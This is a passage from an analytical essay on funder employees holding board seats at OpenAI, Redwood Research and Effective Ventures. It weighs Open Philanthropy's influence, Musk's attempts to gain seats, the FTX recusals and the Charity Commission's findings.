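Toner's history at Open Philanthropy led some people to see the removal as an attempt by the effective altruism movement to take control of OpenAI, but the directors have described it differently. Soon afterwards, Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the decision was about a lack of trust in Altman, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). In an interview the following May, she accused him of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). The directors were defending a controversial decision, but later testimony under oath was similar. McCauley testified that "smaller interactions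 gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman (Courthouse News).

Sutskever's testimony also suggests that the plan came from inside OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he discussed his concerns with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and then either D'Angelo or all three asked him to collect screenshots as evidence. He didn't mention Open Philanthropy in this account. Loeber's commenter, who had followed the news closely, thought Open Philanthropy had been a bystander.

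Altman returned within five days, after most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Toner and McCauley then left the board. Toner said that OpenAI had tried to intimidate her into bringing Altman back. The board had used its legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but the staff and investors had enough power to reverse the decision, and probably would have had as much even if Open Philanthropy had kept its seat.

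Toner's testimony also raises doubts about how much directors learned from being on the board. According to the Daily Journal, she said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the board not knowing about things. Directors have a right to ask for information, but they can't ask about a product they have never heard of. Karnofsky may have been better informed a few years earlier because he planned to be in the office every week, which again suggests the visits mattered more than his board seat.

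### Musk's attempts to get more seats

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and another of its donors, also wanted a say in it. He gave $38 million in its first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on his lawsuit against OpenAI. That is only about a quarter more than Open Philanthropy's grant. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit, but a jury sided with OpenAI in 2026.

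In 2017 Musk and the other founders considered setting up a for-profit subsidiary. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk would have had a majority stake and the right to appoint four of the subsidiary's 12 directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each. Musk told the jury that he expected his stake to shrink quickly.

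According to OpenAI, Musk's opponent in the lawsuit, the talks collapsed that September because the others wouldn't give him absolute control. A few weeks later Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more seats on its board. He left the following February. Musk had given more money than Open Philanthropy and had co-chaired the board since OpenAI's founding, but he couldn't get control, while Open Philanthropy got the one seat it asked for. OpenAI's founders seem to have been willing to give a donor a seat on the board as long as they could still outvote it.

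Zilis's seat is a closer parallel to Karnofsky's, because she was an associate of a donor and not the donor. After Musk left the board, she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly to keep information flowing," and he said yes, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Altman later invited her to join the board, and she served from 2020 to 2023. She testified that she accepted because she believed in OpenAI's mission.

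Zilis had that exchange with Musk before she became a director, so it doesn't prove that she passed him confidential board information. But most boards would want to know about such an arrangement before appointing someone. News coverage of the trial doesn't seem to include a similar message involving Karnofsky, or any document about the terms of his seat.

### What people have said about Karnofsky's influence

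In the 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours asked Karnofsky whether he had made a useful contribution at OpenAI. He said it wouldn't be appropriate to separate what he had done from what OpenAI had done, because as a director he was part of the organization. He did say that OpenAI's leaders were passionately committed to safety, that they had had "plenty of disagreements" with Open Philanthropy about what this meant, and that he was optimistic. At a conference later that year, recorded in *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, he named the grant as one he was excited about.

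In 2023, after having served more than four years on the board, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He said this had brought benefits, but didn't name a decision he had changed. He disagreed with people who thought OpenAI had made the world more dangerous, though he called the question "highly debatable."

An anonymous commenter was a little more specific, in reply to a question online about how Open Philanthropy used its influence on the board. The commenter said that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time thinking about them. The commenter added that it is hard to establish what a board would have done without a particular director, and that there might be legal limits on what anyone could say. The commenter claimed to have talked to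 Karnofsky and looked at messages from around the time of the grant, but readers can't check this.

Another participant recalled hearing from an Open Philanthropy employee that the board seat had led to positive changes, which a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. This is hearsay, and the employee had reason to think well of the grant.

If these accounts are right, Karnofsky's influence came from getting busy people to discuss questions they might otherwise have put off. That can matter a great deal but leaves little evidence. His silence about the details isn't a sign of failure, because a director who takes confidentiality seriously can't defend his record by describing the arguments he won.

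We should be cautious about his optimism, though. In the 2018 interview, he said he worried that people who hoped for money wouldn't criticize him. OpenAI's leaders were then less than a year into a three-year grant, so they had a reason to seem receptive to his ideas.

### Criticisms of the deal

Some critics say that Open Philanthropy bought its seat. Loeber called Toner's seat "bought-and-paid-for," assuming that she had inherited it. This is a roughly fair description of Karnofsky's seat, because Open Philanthropy proposed the money and the seat together and said openly that the seat was the main attraction. The anonymous respondent disputed that OpenAI had needed to sell anything, saying that young organizations commonly give board seats to their major backers and that Altman's attitude had been closer to a friendly invitation. Both descriptions could be accurate, since OpenAI may have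 been happy to have Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy may still have made its offer because of the seat.

Calling the seat "bought" is misleading in one respect, because Open Philanthropy couldn't buy Karnofsky's vote. As a board member, he owed his loyalty to OpenAI. But OpenAI's mission was to make sure AI benefits everyone, so he could sincerely have believed that Open Philanthropy's priorities served that mission best.

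Others approve of the original deal and blame Open Philanthropy for losing the seat. They think people worried about AI risk should have fought to keep a vote on the board of a leading AI laboratory, which was one of the most valuable things they ever had. These critics assume that Open Philanthropy had a right to keep the seat after 2020, which is doubtful, and that one more vote would have made a difference later. In November 2023 the directors who wanted Altman gone lost even though they already had a majority.

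A more serious objection is that, whether or not the board seat achieved its purpose, the grant may have helped OpenAI develop powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. The anonymous respondent thought that OpenAI would have existed anyway, and that without the grant it would probably have looked for new money and set up its for-profit arm earlier. Another participant answered that this kind of research depends partly on luck, so extra money buys more attempts at a breakthrough.

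Open Philanthropy's involvement may also have made OpenAI look safer than it was. People worried about AI risk could take Karnofsky's presence on the board as a reason to trust OpenAI or work there, and some have said it reassured them. This resembles Selznick's formal co-optation, since OpenAI could have gained support from Karnofsky's visible position even if he never changed a decision. If he did change some decisions, the reassurance may have been justified.

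### The review questions

In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year. It would ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. It would also ask whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how closely the two organizations agreed about the risks. At the end of the three years it would review the grant more thoroughly and consider renewing it.

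Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published the results of any of these reviews, and there is no public sign that it renewed the grant. It may have been disappointed, or it may have decided that an organization with a billion dollars from Microsoft no longer needed donations.

The planned questions might not have settled whether the board seat mattered. Open Philanthropy would consider renewal if OpenAI seemed to be reducing the risks, if Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it do so, or both, so OpenAI could have passed the review even if Karnofsky had had no effect. Karnofsky made the same point in 2018, saying that Open Philanthropy would be happy to continue if OpenAI was a good influence, whether or not Open Philanthropy deserved any of the credit. That is a sensible way to decide on a grant, but it can't show whether board seats are a good way to influence a nonprofit.

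OpenAI's public activities don't settle it either. Karnofsky wanted more research on alignment, and OpenAI did a good deal of it while he was on the board. But Christiano, who led that research from 2017 to 2021, was already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. In February 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Open Philanthropy had favored that kind of caution, but OpenAI had been moving toward it before Karnofsky arrived.

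If Karnofsky did get OpenAI to give more attention to safety, the effect may not have lasted. Toner testified, according to Courthouse News, that safety had a lower priority after OpenAI added a for-profit entity than under the original nonprofit structure. Her testimony concerns OpenAI's general direction, and the organization might have paid even less attention to safety without Karnofsky.

Open Philanthropy openly sought this seat to influence OpenAI, but Karnofsky had only one vote among several, and no public document shows a decision that he changed. OpenAI's board minutes from 2017 to 2021 might show such a decision, as might Open Philanthropy's review of the grant, if it ever completed one. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, so any account he gave today would come from a competitor's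 employee.

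## Funder staff on the boards of Redwood Research and Effective Ventures

OpenAI's other directors could always outvote Holden Karnofsky, but on the board of Redwood Research, founded in 2021, he and one other director could outvote the rest. Effective Ventures was the charity group that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. In April 2023, all four trustees of its American charity were current or former Open Philanthropy employees, so there was no trustee without a tie to that funder who could have taken over a decision about it.

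### A majority on Redwood's first board

Redwood's first directors were Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's adviser Paul Christiano, and Nate Thomas, the chief executive. People with ties to the main funder therefore held two of the three votes and could have replaced Thomas. Whether they also had control under tax law would depend on which entity paid the grants and whether the two men were insiders of that entity. They wouldn't necessarily have voted together, though. Christiano ran another nonprofit, and Redwood's approach drew heavily on his research, so Redwood had good reason to want him as a director even if he hadn't advised Open Philanthropy.

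Open Philanthropy supported Redwood from the beginning, and the grants continued as the board changed.

| When | Support from Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving) | Directors with ties to the funder |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.42 million in four grants | Karnofsky and Christiano |
| August 2022 | $10.7 million over 18 months | Karnofsky and Christiano |
| After August 2022, probably 2023 | $5.3 million | At least one, if the grant came in 2023 |
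| About 2025 | $1.1 million for work with outside researchers | None identified |
| 2026 | More than $70 million over two years (recommended) | None identified |

The first three amounts come from Open Philanthropy, and the fourth from Good Ventures. As far as the public record shows, the largest grant came after the funder's employees had left the board. The 2022 grant was worth about $7 million a year, and the 2026 recommendation is worth over $35 million. Coefficient's spending on AI safety rose steeply over the same years, so the board seats could still have helped Redwood get the earlier grants. However, Redwood evidently didn't need a funder's employee on its board to get funding.

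Ajeya Cotra estimated in *New roles on my team* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical AI safety grants in 2022. If her estimate includes Redwood's grant, Redwood, which had an Open Philanthropy leader on its board, accounted for over 40 percent of the total.

Nick Beckstead investigated the first four grants, which kept Karnofsky out of the most direct role. But Beckstead was assessing a nonprofit whose board included one of the people who ran his employer. Open Philanthropy's short descriptions of the grants don't mention Karnofsky's board seat, in keeping with its 2017 decision to stop publishing such ties by default.

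Cotra had a more direct conflict when she joined Redwood's board in 2023, because she led the program that would normally fund Redwood. If she recused herself from decisions on Redwood's grants, they would fall to someone who reported to her or to a colleague from another program who probably knew less about the research. She may also have overlapped with Karnofsky, who left that November, which would have put two of the funder's employees on a very small board at once.

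### Whether the ties brought in money

In March 2023, an anonymous group of critics called Omega published a long assessment of Redwood, based partly on conversations with current and former staff. They thought poorly controlled conflicts of interest might partly explain why such a young organization had received so much money. They wrote that Redwood had little or no track record beyond its founders' reputations when Open Philanthropy first funded it.

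According to the critics, Redwood had received much more from Open Philanthropy than any other nonprofit laboratory it funded, except OpenAI. Karnofsky served on the boards of both. The pattern is consistent with board seats leading to favoritism, but also with the funder wanting a seat wherever it spent the most. The Gates Foundation, for example, uses the size of its funding to decide when to sponsor a seat.

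The critics also estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times as much funding as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, that had a similar number of people working on AI alignment. That probably overstates the gap. By the critics' own account, about a third of Redwood's money paid for Constellation, its shared office. Without that third, the 2022 grant comes to about $4.8 million a year over its 18 months, or about 1.6 times CHAI's $3 million. This excludes any money Redwood still had from 2021. Redwood also paid junior and mid-level engineers $150,000 to $250,000 a year, while doctoral students at Berkeley earned less than $50,000, so the same number of people cost Redwood far more.

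People at the funder thought well of Redwood from the start. Christiano and Cotra both praised it publicly when it launched, well before Cotra joined its board. A foundation trustee in Washington State described the same sequence to Tremblay-Boire, with a good opinion of the nonprofit preceding the board seat.

Thomas replied for Redwood Research and accepted some of the criticism but, as another participant pointed out, didn't address conflicts of interest. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker answered a narrower complaint, that the funder had neglected promising academics. The grantmaker hadn't decided against them but had been slow to contact them, partly because of a rush of applications from nonprofits that had lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

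Other participants disagreed about whether the seat was a problem. One thought it normal and responsible for a funder to have a seat, and noted that people had faulted FTX's investors for not having board seats. Another argued that the money wouldn't have gone to other laboratories, because Open Philanthropy had enough money but too little time to evaluate grants. A third replied that Redwood had probably taken up an unusual amount of that time because of the board tie. If that is right, a seat can hurt other applicants even if nobody favors the grantee, because a senior employee who spends hours governing one nonprofit has less time to assess others.

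### Less reason to publish

The critics also argued that Redwood didn't need to write up its results to satisfy its main funder, Open Philanthropy. The funder's staff knew Redwood's leaders, and many worked at Constellation, for which Open Philanthropy paid Redwood, so they could easily hear about unpublished research. Donors without those connections had much less information.

This complicates Fama and Jensen's idea that a donor on the board reassures other donors, because other donors can't check the board member's judgment if the nonprofit publishes little. Redwood may then find it harder to attract other donors and become more dependent on its current funder.

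According to the critics, Redwood had received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by March 2023, so about 94 percent of that money came from Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by FTX, had promised another $6.6 million that Redwood never received. Even that grant might not have involved an entirely fresh assessment of Redwood, because Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's first grants to Redwood, had become chief executive of the foundation that created the fund.

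The funder's access is less clearly the reason Redwood published so little. The critics thought Redwood's main concern was the time needed to write up early results that it wanted mostly for planning its own research. They estimated that writing up results takes 10 to 20 percent of the time spent on a project, and thought that time well spent. A nonprofit with no funder on its board could easily have made the same choice, and a funder that wants more publications can ask for them when it makes a grant.

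### Who chose Redwood's research

Christiano had some influence on Redwood's agenda, since he had proposed one of its first projects, but this influence seems to have come from his research rather than his board vote. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood part-time, also influenced its priorities without having a board seat.

The best evidence about the funder's influence concerns how fast Redwood grew. In his reply for Redwood Research, Thomas called scaling up too quickly its most important error. He recalled that Karnofsky and Cotra both raised this concern with him "multiple times." He went ahead because he worried that waiting for a clearer research plan would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to work in the field.

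Karnofsky was probably a director then, and if so, he and Christiano could have stopped the expansion by voting together. Karnofsky seems to have advised against it and let the chief executive ignore the advice, as his essay on nonprofit boards recommends for most questions. Cotra gave the same advice, apparently before she joined the board. Thomas described these warnings while admitting a mistake, and he had little apparent reason to invent them, since they made his decision look worse.

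Redwood later shrank from a peak of 15 researchers to 10 by March 2023. Karnofsky and Cotra had wanted it to move in that direction, but by then Thomas had changed his mind about growth and the FTX money had disappeared.

Redwood also changed its research agenda several times. The critics blamed a shortage of senior researchers and didn't claim that the board or Open Philanthropy had ordered the changes. This is some evidence that neither did, because the critics had talked to staff and were looking for problems with the funder's role. But staff may not know what directors say privately to a chief executive.

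The critics did report informal pressure at Constellation. More than ten people had told them they felt they should defer or behave in certain ways there, which the critics thought might mean fitting in with what funders and senior leaders seemed to want. Another commenter objected that the claim was too vague to judge, and a woman who used the office said she had never felt she needed to defer. If there was such pressure, it came from sharing an office with grantmakers, and it would also have affected employees of other organizations whose boards had no funder staff.

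People tied to the funder could have decided Redwood's strategy, but no public evidence shows that they did. In the one known disagreement, the chief executive got his way. Board minutes from 2021 to 2024 could show whether that was typical.

### Two funders on the boards of Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures consists of two separate charities, one British and one American, that worked closely together. By November 2022, they were the legal home of about a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and GovAI. Each project had its own leader, but the charities' trustees had legal authority over every project. At least seven people who served as trustees between 2022 and 2024 had ties to Open Philanthropy, FTX's philanthropy or both.

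| Trustee | Board | Tie to a funder | Left the boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | British and American | Chief executive of the FTX Foundation; formerly at Open Philanthropy | August 2023 |
| Will MacAskill | British | Unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund | During the regulator's inquiry |
| Claire Zabel | British, from 2019 | Led a grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy | Early 2024 |
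| Nicole Ross | American, from 2022 | Formerly at Open Philanthropy | Early 2024 |
| Zach Robinson | American, from April 2023 | Formerly Open Philanthropy's chief of staff | Unclear |
| Eli Rose | American from April 2023, then British | At Open Philanthropy when he became a trustee | Unclear |
| Anna Weldon | American, from February 2024 | Director of internal operations at Open Philanthropy | Unclear |

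At least two trustees have no known job at either funder. Tasha McCauley, who was also an OpenAI director, sat on the British board, and Rebecca Kagan sat on the American board until April 2023.

In some of these cases, the funder recruited the grantee's leaders rather than placing its own staff at the grantee. Beckstead and MacAskill helped found Effective Ventures more than a decade before FTX failed, so they were trustees long before they worked with FTX's philanthropy. FTX's money could then have influenced an organization they already governed.

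### Staying out of decisions about FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The British charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. It had to decide whether to return the money, and two of its trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, had close ties to the donor. By December 2, the other trustees had told the Charity Commission that they had excluded both men, whom they called "non-participating" trustees, from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy.

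This exclusion was hard to keep narrow. According to *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023), it also affected many decisions that weren't about FTX but where the effects of the collapse were important context. For example, the charity couldn't easily set a project's budget without discussing how much it might have to repay. Beckstead said he had missed "a substantial fraction" of the business on both boards and could no longer contribute enough. MacAskill, who was still a trustee that September, said he too had stayed out of much of the board's work.

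Beckstead remained a trustee for nine months after the collapse, and MacAskill stayed longer. One critic asked why a charity in crisis would keep trustees who couldn't take part in so much of its work. In *Should EVF consider appointing new board members*, an American trustee explained that the board wanted the results of an independent investigation before deciding whether to remove anyone. Zabel said that the British board had considered a leave of absence but concluded that it would conflict with a trustee's duties.

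The law firm Mintz finished the investigation in September 2023, after Beckstead had left. Robinson, the American charity's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the firm had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. The investigation and related legal work cost over $750,000.

Recusal seems to have kept the two men out of decisions about FTX, but this was an unusually easy test because FTX was bankrupt. The remaining trustees could not hope for future grants from it and had no reason to avoid offending its representatives. When a trustee steps out of a discussion about a solvent funder, the other trustees may still want its money.

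The harder test would have been before the collapse, when FTX was giving money away and hoped to give much more. Robinson says Effective Ventures had a conflict-of-interest policy then but rarely discussed it, and that the board's culture didn't encourage trustees to ask one another to step aside. In 2022, some Effective Ventures projects spent money the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Robinson calls this a clear mistake but attributes it to weak financial controls, not to the trustees' ties.

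### What the Charity Commission found

The Charity Commission opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. One of the two issues it examined was the charity's governance, including its trustees' relationships with its funders. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that Beckstead's and MacAskill's roles had led to "a lack of clarity" about whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time.

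The Commission also criticized the charity's procedures for conflicts of interest. The charity's governing document explained how to manage conflicts, but trustees and staff had received no formal training or guidance on recognizing and reporting them. The charity didn't require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, the month before FTX failed. The Commission said the lack of a formal process "opened the charity up to risk."

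But the Commission found "no evidence to suggest that there were any unmanaged conflicts of interest" over money from the FTX Foundation, and no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. The other trustees had responded quickly to FTX's collapse, and the charity agreed to return about $4.2 million. Effective Ventures (2024) quoted the favorable finding on conflicts in its statement. Amy Spiller, the Commission's head of investigations, said in its press release that it was satisfied with the steps the trustees took to resolve any conflicts with FTX.

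The Commission criticized an arrangement in which a serious conflict of interest could easily have gone unnoticed, but it found no sign that a conflict had done any harm. It could only find conflicts that left evidence, and a trustee who quietly avoided a subject because it might annoy a donor probably wouldn't have left any.

The published findings on conflicts concern only FTX. Zabel was on the same board for most of the inquiry while working for Open Philanthropy, and the Commission didn't comment on her position. Its inquiry also didn't cover the American charity, where Open Philanthropy's ties were strongest.

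### When every trustee has the same tie

In April 2023 Kagan left the American board because she disagreed with its strategy, and Robinson and Rose joined. Michael Plant pointed out in a comment on *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (2023) that all four trustees were now current or former Open Philanthropy staff, which he called a "conflict of interest nightmare." He thought the charity was supposed to balance the interests of everyone in the effective altruism movement, and doubted it could if the whole board came from its largest donor.

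Robinson and Ross also worked for Effective Ventures, which made recusal even harder. The following examples show who could have decided various questions if everyone with a conflict had recused themselves.

| Decision in April 2023 | Trustees with a reason to stay out | Trustees left |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to repay money from FTX | Beckstead | Robinson, Ross, Rose |
| How well the chief executive handled FTX's claims | Beckstead, Robinson, probably Ross | Rose |
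| The terms of an Open Philanthropy grant, if only its current staff stay out | Rose | Beckstead, Robinson, Ross |
| The same grant, if former staff stay out too | All four | Nobody |

In the second case, the only trustee left works for Open Philanthropy. Excluding people with ties to one funder can therefore give more weight to people with ties to another. Something similar happened on the British board after November 2022, when Beckstead and MacAskill withdrew from much of its work and Zabel was one of the few trustees who could still take part in all of it. Zabel said at the time that the crisis was also creating urgent work in her job at Open Philanthropy, so she was short of time when the charity especially needed her.

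Requiring former staff of its largest donor to recuse themselves would have left the American board unable to decide anything about that donor. Letting them take part would have meant relying on three people who used to work there. That might be reasonable, since a former employee has no salary at stake, but former colleagues can share friendships and opinions that a recusal rule doesn't address.

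Some people rejected the idea that a grantmaker should automatically recuse herself from grants to an organization she governs. In a discussion of Zabel's two roles, one commenter argued that board membership is only correlated with a conflict of interest, and that people should worry about the specific influences that might bias the decision. The argument has some merit, because a trustee might know enough to be a charity's toughest critic. But outsiders can check whether a grantmaker holds a board seat far more easily than they can judge her motives.

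The funder's influence at Effective Ventures also went beyond its employees' seats. In 2019, Open Philanthropy's chief executive took part in choosing a new executive director for the Centre for Effective Altruism, without having a vote. Another comment on *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* recalled this search. The Centre had said that the chief executive gave the search committee extensive advice and contributed to its final recommendation to the trustees.

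### Rebuilding the boards

The British charity added Lincoln Quirk as a trustee in June 2023. In February 2024, its chief executive, Rob Gledhill, announced in *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* that Zabel, McCauley and Ross were stepping down. All three had wanted to leave earlier but stayed until the charities could find replacements. Rose moved to the British board and Weldon joined the American one. Johnstuart Winchell, who ran a nonprofit that helps charities advertise, was also to join the British board.

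Everyone who was a trustee when FTX collapsed eventually left. Rebuilding the boards removed their ties to FTX but only reduced their ties to Open Philanthropy, the remaining large funder. Weldon worked there when she joined, and Rose had worked there when he first became a trustee.

This is at least partly because trustees were hard to recruit. For months after the collapse, the boards met for an hour twice a week, on top of their other duties, and trustees faced legal risk and public criticism. Open Philanthropy's staff already knew the movement and its organizations, so they may have been among the few people able and willing to serve. Weldon later agreed to become the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief operating officer, so the charity was also recruiting from its funder through ordinary hiring.

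The charities also improved their procedures. According to Robinson, candidates now declare their conflicts before joining, and the leaders of the sponsored projects can object to finalists. Trustees must also disclose any relevant conflict whenever the board votes. They recuse themselves more often than the rules require, and he worries slightly that this now happens too often and deprives the board of useful advice.

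The two charities also decided to make their projects independent, a process that began in late 2023. This was a far bigger strategic decision than any known vote at Redwood, and trustees with ties to Open Philanthropy helped make it. But most of the projects wanted to leave, and the reasons Robinson gives concern the projects' needs, such as no longer sharing one another's legal and financial risks. Nothing he describes suggests that the funder pushed for it.

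Robinson thought the final boards, with four American trustees and three British ones, were too small to handle conflicts and resignations well, and he planned a board of five for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Redwood's first board also had three members. If Karnofsky and Christiano had both recused themselves from a decision affecting Open Philanthropy, only Thomas would have been left to vote on his own plans.
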